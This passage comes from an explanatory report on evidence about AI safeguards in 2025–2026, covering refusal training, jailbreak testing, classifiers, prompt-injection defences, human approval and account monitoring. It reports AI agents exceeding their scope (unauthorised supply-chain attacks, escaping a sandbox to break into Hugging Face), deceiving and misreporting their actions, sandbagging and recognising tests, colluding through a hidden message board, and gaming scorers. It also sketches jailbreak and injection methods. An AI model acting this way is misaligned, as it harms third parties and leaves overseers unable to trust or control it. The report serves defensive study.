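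The share of responses that reviewers considered clearly unsafe fell by a third in the controlled experiment and by half between o3 and GPT-5. A separate test used 620 prompts related to biological weapons, some of them harmless. Of GPT-5's unsafe responses to these prompts, 14.7% posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

Part of the gain in helpfulness comes from how OpenAI's automatic grader measured it. The grader gave a bare refusal 1 point out of 4 and a refusal with safety advice 2 points, so a model could gain a point on malicious requests by adding safety advice to its refusals. The safety results are more convincing, because outside reviewers who used their own judgement broadly agreed with the grader, but they still considered about one response in ten unsafe. The prompts also came from ordinary traffic, while a determined attacker would keep rewording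 a request until it worked.

### Resistance to attack in 2026

OpenAI now tests its models against attackers of that kind. OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests for its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) without the classifiers and other safeguards used in the released product, so the results reflect the model alone. Other models act as the attackers, and OpenAI trains Astra to resist the attacks they find.

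A model trained in this way might only learn to recognise the methods of the attackers used in its training. OpenAI therefore took half of the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacker not used in training. In another test, attackers adapt to the model's answers over several messages, and the model passes only if it resists every attempt. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models in both tests. This is good evidence that safety training in 2026 teaches models to do more than refuse suspicious wording.

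OpenAI's model went from resisting 96.23% of prompt injections hidden in outside material, such as emails, to resisting 99.79%. Successful attacks fell from about 38 in 1,000 to about 2. That would be a large improvement for the refund agent, but strangers can email the agent as often as they like. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, someone who sent 500 malicious emails would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. The retailer would therefore still want the harness to block access to other customers' records.

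The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has also found improvement in safeguards. According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, AISI could bypass the safeguards of every system it had tested by December 2025. But the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of requests, had grown from minutes to several hours over successive models. These results cover whole systems, so safety training accounts for only part of the improvement.

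A new version of a model can also be less safe than the previous one. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November 2026, had become less resistant to jailbreaks, and made both models more careful with high-risk requests. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the company's account and describes the problem as partly fixed. Results from one version are therefore weak evidence about the next, even when the same developer uses similar methods.

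### Training against covert actions

Refusal training deals mainly with people who ask for something harmful. A misaligned model might do harm that nobody requested and conceal it. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published a study of whether training could prevent this. It focused on covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test.

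The researchers wrote a short policy against covert actions and used deliberative alignment to train o3 and o4-mini to reason about it. They then tested the models in more than 180 simulated settings. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Because the test settings differed from those used in training, this reduction of about thirtyfold suggests that the models had learned something more general than a list of forbidden acts.

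However, the models often wrote in their chains of thought that they were probably being tested. When the researchers altered how aware the models were of the test, the models took fewer covert actions if they believed they were being tested and more if they did not. The researchers therefore could not rule out that the training worked partly because the models recognised the tests.

If a model can recognise tests, its measured rate of covert action could be far below its rate in real use. Suppose a trained model recognises 90% of test runs as tests and never acts covertly in them, but acts covertly in 4% of the rest. The measured rate would be 0.4%. In real use, where the model would rarely have reason to suspect a test, the rate would be close to 4%. That is still lower than 13%, but about ten times the measured rate.

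The researchers also tried the method on a model they had first trained to pursue a hidden goal. The model mostly stopped pursuing it, but further red teaming still found bad behaviour. The study did not address the hardest case, a model that deceives its developers during training to keep its own goals.

Test awareness is still a problem with newer models. In its system card for Astra, OpenAI warns that finding no failures in its tests does not show that the model is reliable in every setting, partly because the model may realise it is being tested. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly in evaluations without being noticed, the model succeeded. The news site Transformer quotes OpenAI's conclusion that if the model tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

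OpenAI has not shown that Astra does this without instructions, though Transformer also quotes an OpenAI researcher, Marcus Williams, who is very worried that it does so on safety-related tasks it dislikes. OpenAI calls the model's alignment its main protection against misaligned behaviour, with monitoring as an additional layer, even though its tests might fail to measure alignment if the model were hiding something.

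### Opposite results for Astra and Sol

OpenAI also compared Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on simulations of its employees' coding tasks. UK AISI compared the same two models in simulated security tests and found the opposite ranking.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: serious misbehaviour flagged in 54,218 coding tasks | 34 (about 6 per 10,000) | 73 (about 13 per 10,000) |
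| AISI: runs with a completed, unauthorised supply-chain attack | 29.2% | 6.3% |

The first row comes from *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket. Socket says some of Astra's 34 cases were serious. In one, Astra took a service's login details and used them to read workplace messages. Astra also searched for login details more often than Sol did, though it had fewer flags overall.

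In a supply-chain attack, someone puts malicious code into software that other people install. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. Nobody had asked for these attacks, and their targets were outside the scope of the task. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed parts of the simulation were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked other simulated targets. GPT-5.5, an older model, completed no attacks, but Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* notes that AISI gave it a smaller set of tests.

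Both comparisons can be accurate, because they measure different things. Most coding tasks offer little reason to attack anyone, whereas a security test requires the model to find ways into computers. Completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, and Astra is much more skilled than Sol. Some of the gap between 6.3% and 29.2% may therefore reflect attacks that Sol would have started but could not finish. This distinction matters little to anyone who might be attacked, because if a model's capabilities improve faster than its behaviour, its worst behaviour can do more harm even as its average behaviour improves.

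Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. It received an automated reply with the instruction to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Training a model to ask first is useful, but only if somebody is there to answer. The retailer's harness can do more by holding a refund until an employee responds. Eastern Eye reports that Astra also sometimes took actions it recognised as out of scope, for instance because it considered them harmless.

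AISI ran these tests with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, so the results show how the model behaves when its safety training is the main protection, not how often the released product would carry out an attack. AISI considers the main limitation to be that the model may suspect it is in a simulation. This could make it behave better, to pass the test, or worse, because it thinks nobody will be hurt. The model disobeyed its instructions in either case, and simulation cannot explain all such behaviour, because AISI also found agents exceeding their limits in 10 of 122 runs on the live internet.

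### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems and one of the researchers behind safe completions, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and did not always report its actions accurately.

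One reason may be that OpenAI wanted the model to be more persistent. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, GPT-6.1 Astra was less inclined to give up when a task became difficult, and OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. Training that rewards a model for finishing tasks can also teach it to get around obstacles, and the refund agent's $50 limit is an obstacle to satisfying a customer.

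Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI planned to correct the model itself by keeping the same base model, looking for the cause of the deception, and using more reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had also changed its models' environment, briefly pausing training of its most capable systems and resuming only after cutting off their internet access.

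The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out nearly two months after the cancellation. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI reports that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models detect them more often. His suspicion is reasonable, but nobody knows how much this detection changed the scores.

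The cancellation still supports testing the model before release. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra, every deployer would have received a model that tended to exceed its authority, and many would have had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's. The tests detected that tendency, but failing to detect it in another model would be much weaker evidence that the tendency was absent, especially if that model were better at recognising tests.

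### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

Developers can also try to make a model safe by limiting what it knows. A model that never learned a dangerous technique cannot reveal it from memory, whether or not it recognises a test. Removing documents on dangerous biology from the training data is difficult because they are mixed in with hundreds of millions of others.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built a filter for this purpose. A program first searches every document for words from a list of biological terms. About 92% of documents contain too few of these terms to need further checking. A small classifier then selects which of the rest to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used in training. In a stricter version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search flagged, 8% to 10% of the total.

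The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without filtering, and tested them on multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless biology related to dangerous work. The original test was easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scored 46%, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone and added a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models scored about as well as chance. They showed no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

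The most important test was whether someone could restore the knowledge by training the model further. Earlier safeguards had done badly on this test. Researchers had found that safety training often changes a model's behaviour only superficially, leaving dangerous abilities in place, and that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, could undo the change. Even training on harmless data could undo it by accident.

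O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a form of safety training that scrambles a model's internal activations when a dangerous topic comes up. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered models' knowledge of the removed biology. The filtered models also kept much of their resistance through 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the relevant biology, more than ten times as much as earlier methods could withstand.

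The attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end processors. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 training steps could easily run thousands. They think the real obstacle is finding good training material, since the harmless stand-in they used had cost its makers over $200,000. They do not know how much material a real attacker would need, so it is hard to say how much protection this obstacle offers.

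Filtering also does little when someone gives the model the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers, and the filtered models did well when they could read the relevant abstract before answering. Circuit breaking made it harder for a model to use the abstract, so the two methods complemented each other. But no combination worked when the researchers both trained the model further and gave it the abstract.

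An agent with a search tool can look for what the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could use the same search tool without the model, so the model would add little. That argument is fair for a fact stated plainly on one page, but it is less reassuring if the agent can find scattered papers and explain how they fit together, which the multiple-choice questions did not test.

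A provider that keeps control of its model could benefit from this limitation. It could keep dangerous material out of the model, store it in a separate database, and give access only to vetted researchers, who could then supply the model with the missing knowledge. This would combine a model-level safeguard with a system-level one, and an attacker who jailbroke the public version would find less dangerous knowledge in it.

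Filtering works less well for behaviour than for facts. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, whereas a tendency such as rudeness can emerge without such documents. They also suspect that a model may need to understand bad behaviour to avoid it.

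The experiment also used small models that could not hold a conversation and were less capable than other open-weight models of their size. A much larger model might use ordinary science to work out some of the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues recommend repeating the work on larger models to see whether the protection still works.

### Why open-weight models depend on this layer

Loss of safety training matters most for open-weight models. When a developer runs a model on its own computers, it can check requests, suspend accounts and prevent users from altering the weights. Someone who downloads the weights can run them without the developer's classifiers and train them further without anyone noticing. Only the safeguards inside the weights are sure to come with the download, and most kinds of safety training are easy to remove.

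Whether this is a problem depends on who runs the model. A retailer that downloads an open-weight model can still give its refund agent a $50 limit and a filter for incoming email. These safeguards protect the retailer from dishonest customers as well as they would with a rented model. They don't protect against someone who downloads the model to misuse it, because that person decides whether to install them. The remaining protections are then mostly defences in the outside world, such as DNA screening, and whatever the developer did before publishing the weights.

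O'Brien and colleagues cite research from 2024 which found that open-weight models tended to trail closed ones by only six to twelve months. If that gap still holds, a dangerous ability that a developer now keeps behind classifiers could soon appear in an open-weight model that anyone can alter. Developers of open-weight models also have to find serious flaws before release, because nobody can recall every copy of a published model, whereas a company can switch off a hosted model the same day it discovers a flaw.

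## Experiments on safeguards around the model

The best-documented experiments on safeguards around a model concern Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For agents, researchers have also tested permission limits enforced by ordinary software. There is less evidence on human approval and account monitoring.

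### How Anthropic builds its classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start from a written list of rules, which they call a constitution. Under the rules for chemical weapons, for example, a model may explain high-school chemistry but may not help anyone purify restricted chemicals. The researchers then turn the rules into training data:

1. A model without safety training writes requests that cover the rules, along with harmful and harmless answers.
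2. The researchers translate and reword these examples and add known jailbreak techniques, so that the same content appears in many forms.
3. A model invents further attacks.
4. The researchers train the classifiers on all of this and on a large pool of harmless text, which teaches them to leave ordinary questions alone.

If a new threat appears, the researchers can change the rules and train new classifiers without touching the main model.

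The 2025 design has two classifiers. One reads the user's request, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it. After each token, the second classifier estimates how likely the full answer is to be harmful, and if the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. Users can therefore start reading at once instead of waiting for a check of the whole text.

### The 2025 tests

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who found a universal jailbreak for an early version of its safeguards. About 183 active participants tried to get answers to ten questions about weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. The participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten questions that met this standard.

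One report seemed to succeed. Sharma and colleagues then found that a software error had let through up to 128 tokens of an answer after the classifier flagged it. The classifier had worked correctly, so testing it alone would not have revealed the error.

This early version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Anthropic's chatbot, which made it unusable as a product. A later, more selective version raised refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It cut the success rate of a set of automated attacks from 86% to under 5%. However, the 3,000 hours of human red teaming tested only the early version, so they don't show how well the later one resists human attackers. When Anthropic opened a public demonstration for a week in February 2025, four people got past the safeguards on all eight questions, one of them with a universal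 jailbreak.

The researchers also replayed a sample of the red teamers' prompts against different sets of safeguards.

| Safeguards in place | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | About 16% |
| Safety training | About 14% |
| Safety training and request classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

This is one of the few direct comparisons between a model-level and a system-level safeguard, and the classifiers provided nearly all the protection. But the comparison favours them. The prompts came from people attacking a system with classifiers, and most of their attempts had already failed. People facing only the safety training would have written different prompts and kept the ones that worked. The comparison also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and developers have improved their safety training since.

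### The 2026 redesigns

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that later testing found in the 2025 design. Some attackers scattered pieces of a harmful request through a longer, harmless text, and the request classifier failed to detect it. Others got the model to disguise its answer, which the answer classifier failed to detect because it checked answers without the request.

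These tricks also make the model less competent. On a set of very hard science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. An attacker who gets past the filter may therefore receive bad advice. But since one attack reduced accuracy much less than the other, someone might find an attack that reduces it even less.

Anthropic tried three new designs. The exchange classifier reads the answer together with the request. The two-stage cascade uses a small exchange classifier to check everything and passes about a tenth of the traffic to a larger one. In the production system, a probe checks everything and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines their scores. The table compares these designs with a retest of the older one. An attack counts as a serious vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers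 to more than five of eight weapons questions.

| Design | Serious vulnerabilities | Per thousand attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (older design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, retested | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Production system | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

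The clearest improvement is the fall in cost. A safeguard that costs a thirtieth as much as its predecessor is cheap enough for a company to run on every conversation.

Refusals fell by less than Cunningham and colleagues' comparison suggests. They contrast the production system's 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, a more than sevenfold drop. But the 2025 figure came from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals, and the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic in the retest. The production system also refuses slightly more than the two designs before it. At 0.05%, it blocks about 500 in every million requests, and because real weapons requests are so rare, most of those blocks probably affect harmless users.

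The evidence on vulnerabilities is also limited, despite the many attempts, because so few attacks worked. If the exchange classifier were no better than the older design, there would be about a 25% chance of finding two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities in its share of the attempts. For the production system, the equivalent chance of finding one or none is about 15%. Together, the three new designs had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, and the chance of a result at least that good would be under 5% if they were no better than the older design. These calculations treat attempts as independent, although red teamers build on their own earlier work, and Anthropic changed the rewards and the questions between rounds. The new designs are probably harder to break than the older one, but the evidence for ranking them against each other is weak.

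Nobody in the paid programme found a jailbreak that got detailed answers to every question past the two-stage cascade. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. Red teamers in the programme then spent about 1,700 hours on the production system without finding a universal jailbreak. That is a good result, but it is weak evidence about what the best attackers could do, because the programme had also missed the universal jailbreaks that outside experts found for the cascade.

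### What probes add

A probe needs very little computation because the main model has already computed the activations it reads. For each token, the probe multiplies every activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for one medium-sized open-weight model, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate classifier.

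Training a probe to classify unfinished text is difficult because two conversations may start with the same harmless sentences and only one become dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe to rate the shared opening as 50% likely to be harmful. Anthropic's method gives most weight to the places where the probe's harm scores are highest, so the probe can rate the opening as harmless without penalty. The method also averages scores over 16 tokens to prevent a single odd word from blocking an answer.

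On about 7,000 attacks recorded in earlier red teaming, the probe did almost as well as the better of two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with that classifier worked better than combining the two classifiers. The probe's scores were also less correlated with that classifier's scores than the two classifiers' scores were with each other, so common-cause failure is less of a problem for the probe and that classifier.

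There are some reasons for caution. The people who wrote the recorded attacks were not trying to fool a probe. The researchers used the same attacks to choose the weights for the two scores and to test the combination, although equal weights did nearly as well. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific questions than the separate classifiers did, which is a real drawback for chemists and biologists.

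### Prompt injection and the limits of filters

Classifiers for weapons questions screen for a fairly narrow range of content. Prompt injections are harder to filter because the unwanted instructions can be about anything. For example, "Send the file to this address" is dangerous if it comes from a stranger instead of the user.

Several defences train a model to ignore injected instructions or use a filter to detect them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of these, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The original tests had mainly used fixed lists of attacks, which a defence can learn to stop without becoming much more resistant to other attacks.

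Attackers can also combine injection with ordinary software bugs. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. Its testers chained conventional security flaws with a hijack of the agent, and the attack succeeded about half the time. Under some conditions, an attacker could have controlled the session remotely and impersonated the user. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. A better-trained model might have resisted the hijack, but the conventional flaws were in the software around it.

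### Enforcing permissions in ordinary code

Google DeepMind's CaMeL avoids the need to recognise an injection. Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, give the example of a user who asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. Bob's address and the name of the document are in the meeting notes, which someone else may have edited. CaMeL handles the request in four steps:

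1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program that will open the notes, find the address and the document's name, fetch the document and send it.
2. When the program needs information from the notes, a separate model extracts it. This model has no tools, so an instruction hidden in the notes cannot make it send anything.
3. The software that runs the program labels each piece of data with its source and with who may see it. Anything derived from that data keeps the labels.
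4. Before each action, the software checks the labels against rules written in ordinary code. A rule might allow the document to go only to people who already have access to it. If the action breaks a rule, the software blocks it or asks the user.

The planning model never receives the notes, so text in them cannot add a step to the program. The notes can still contain false data, such as a stranger's address in place of Bob's, and preventing its use depends on the rules in the last step.

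The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, travel and banking tasks while reading material that may contain injections. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. That is a modest loss for a guarantee that doesn't depend on how clever the attacker is. But the guarantee applies only to what the rules cover, and someone has to write and update rules for every tool.

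In the refund example, CaMeL would stop the hidden instruction to attach ten customers' addresses, because the plan would not include looking them up. It would not stop the false claim about the kettle, because the claim is just data and the retailer built the agent to pay refunds.

The approach lowers performance more when an agent's actions are hard to plan in advance. An agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen normally chooses each click after seeing the result of the last one. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), Foerster and colleagues had the planning model write a complete program in advance, with branches for what might appear on screen. Their agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on a standard test of computer use. The design did not prevent every attack, because an attacker could still alter what appeared on the screen to push the agent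 down a different branch of its plan.

Meta's Agents Rule of Two (2025) is simpler and needs no special software. Under the rule, an unsupervised agent should have at most two of three abilities: reading untrusted material, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside world. The refund agent has all three. The retailer could remove one, perhaps by letting the agent draft refunds but not issue them, or keep a person involved. The rule is crude, since a $45 refund and a bank transfer both count as changing something, but a small business can apply it in an afternoon.

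The Frontier Model Forum lists other limits, including caps on how often an agent can use a service and how long it can work alone. All of them depend on the software that enforces them, and several sandboxes (isolated environments for running agents) failed in 2026.

### How often people approve what an agent asks

Many safeguards leave the decision to a person when a rule doesn't settle the matter. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approve 93% of the permission requests they see. They might approve so many because most requests are reasonable, or because they have stopped reading them. A better measure of their oversight would be how often they approve requests they should refuse. Airports collect this kind of data on baggage screeners by inserting images of weapons into the scans.

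Another Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that new users let the coding agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in. This may be a sensible way to supervise code changes that a programmer can undo, but it would be a poor way to supervise payments.

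Anthropic has tried to reduce the number of permission prompts in two ways. One is to run the agent in a sandbox, where it rarely needs to ask because it can't reach anything important. Anthropic reported in 2025 that this cut prompts by 84% in its internal use. The other is auto mode, in which a classifier approves routine actions. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of a small set of real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. That is worse than a careful person would do, though perhaps better than someone who approves requests without reading them.

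Human reviewers are more useful when they review a few difficult cases. The Frontier Model Forum expects them to be harder to exploit than automated monitors in the near term, because they judge ambiguous cases better. But they are slow and expensive, and users may not want a company's employees to read their conversations.

### Monitoring whole accounts

Public evidence on account monitoring consists mostly of cases in which it worked. OpenAI said in October 2025 that since February 2024 it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks that broke its rules. This shows that monitoring catches some organised misuse. But even OpenAI doesn't know how many abusers it missed, which is the most important number, so these networks could be most of the total or a small part of it.

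Monitoring depends on records, and keeping them has drawbacks. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it began requiring customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks and shut down successful attacks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* acknowledges that this creates real problems with customers. A hospital or law firm, for example, may have good reasons to want its data deleted immediately.

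Monitoring results can also change how the model itself behaves. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of questions when the user has been flagged as potentially high-risk. The flags supply some of the context that a single chemistry question lacks, but a criminal can evade them by opening a new account.

### How much effort it takes to defeat safeguards

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by AISI in December 2025, compares how long AISI's experts took to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse requests in two leading systems released six months apart. They needed 10 minutes for the earlier system, using a method that was already public, and more than seven hours for the later one, which required a new method. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

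The averages don't show how much resistance to jailbreaks varies between systems and types of request. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads a red team at AISI, describes a system that took about five hours to break for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful requests. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. Companies put their strongest classifiers where the possible harm is greatest, so a system's resistance to questions about pathogens is weak evidence of how well it resists requests for help with fraud.

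More capable models are not reliably harder to jailbreak. Across the models in a public competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in resistance to attack. AISI thinks the effort a developer puts into its defences matters much more. Greater capability can make a system easier to attack if the model understands a language or code that a weaker monitoring model does not.

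Results from 2026 are mixed. In February, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that AISI's red team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. Those six hours can't be compared directly with the seven hours in the earlier test, which concerned biology. In June, Anthropic said that AISI, the US government and others had tested Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak for its cyber capabilities.

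Anthropic still had to withdraw Fable 5 a few days later. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that on 12 June the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, barring foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until 1 July. It believed the government was reacting to a narrow jailbreak, essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. According to Anthropic, the flaws the model found were minor, and other public models could find them too. This account comes from a company whose product had just been shut down, and the government's letter gave no details.

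The dispute shows that the word "jailbreak" is a poor guide to how dangerous a bypass is. Anthropic has since proposed scoring the severity of cyber jailbreaks from 0 to 4, based on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack and how easily others could discover it. On this scale, a jailbreak that let a model find the Log4Shell software flaw would have been serious in December 2021, when nobody else could find the flaw, but would score 0 today because every scanner detects it. The idea is sound, but a developer that scores jailbreaks of its own models has an incentive to score them low.

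### What each safeguard stops, and at what cost

Filters work best on content that is dangerous for almost anyone to have and that few people need. Cybersecurity is harder because the harm often depends on who is asking. Anthropic therefore builds what it calls a safety margin into Fable 5's classifiers, which block many requests that it considers low-risk. Filters now take little computing power to run, so most of the burden falls on security staff whose harmless requests are blocked.

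Permission limits block actions outside the limit whatever caused them, including injections that no filter recognised. They also make the system less useful: performance fell by a few percentage points on AgentDojo and by nearly half or more on computer use. They don't prevent harm within the limit, such as the $45 refund. A human reviewer can catch an improper payment that the rules allow, if they have time to look at the order record. The retailer should probably set tight limits first and have staff review the few refunds that exceed them.

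### Why outside testers find more

Developers choose which attacks to test, how much to pay red teamers and what counts as a success. These choices can favour their own safeguards even if the developers are honest. Participants in Anthropic's 2025 programme earned money once the answers they obtained were half as detailed as an unguarded model's, so they had little reason to look for more powerful attacks. Many of the best-scoring reports exploited the grading instead, for example with very long answers that happened to mention the right terms.

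Government testers have found problems that developers missed. Burges Salmon reports that AISI and CAISI found universal jailbreaks in successive versions of the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and that Anthropic changed the classifiers' architecture as a result. The testers often have better access than a criminal would. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and the chain of thought of its monitoring models. It also switched off some safeguards so AISI could test the others separately. An attack that takes an expert seven hours with this help could take an outsider much longer, so the result is a cautious estimate of a system's strength.

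This access is voluntary, and the developers decide what to share. A company with weak safeguards could refuse to take part, and its customers would have to rely on the company's own figures.

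## What incidents with AI agents show

In the experiments described so far, people set out to break safeguards. In July and August 2026, four incidents became public in which AI agents, without being asked to, acted against real people or organisations while trying to finish a task. Three happened during security tests in which developers or evaluators had switched off some of the usual safeguards, and the fourth involved a man who wanted a place in a fitness class.

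### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. It used a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a secret code, called a flag. OpenAI had switched off its cyber classifiers to measure the models' full ability, and the agents also ran without the system instructions and automatic reviews that its products use. The main safeguard was isolating each agent in its own sandbox without direct internet access. Agents fetched any software they needed through an internal service called Artifactory.

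Agents found previously unknown flaws in Artifactory and used it to reach the internet from 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they ran commands on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. None of OpenAI's safeguards stopped them. The attack shrank when many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and Hugging Face cut off their access the next day.

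OpenAI asked METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages through Artifactory, and about 700 of these joined the attack.

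The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues in its files about how the test was scored. They had worked out how to calculate the flags without exploiting anything, but expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. In fact, the scorer checked only whether the flags were correct.

Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's tests, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents also influenced each other. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in, although their written reasoning showed that they knew the attack was outside their task. Lu and Bengio quote one agent's justification: "task impossible. Peers doing it. We should continue." At least one agent judged the activity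 malicious and did not join.

Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was somewhat cautious. This is compatible with what the investigators found. The agents were not trying to damage Hugging Face, but they knowingly exceeded their task, so this was misalignment and not just an accident.

OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop them:

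- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and found that agents had reached the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.
- On 5 July, after Artifactory had crashed, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the flaws it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July.

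The alert that led OpenAI to the attack came on 19 July and concerned agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems. The company connected this activity with Hugging Face on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced a break-in by an unknown attacker. Detection therefore took 11 days from the agents' return to the internet, or nearly eight weeks from the first signs in May. The monitoring software had raised alarms in time, but the people who received them did not understand how serious they were, and the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not know about the message board.

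OpenAI also found causes in the model's training. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release had led the attack. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and some of the training had rewarded cheating. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI's later review found that this kind of probing became more common as a training run progressed.

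### Claude models that thought they were in a simulation

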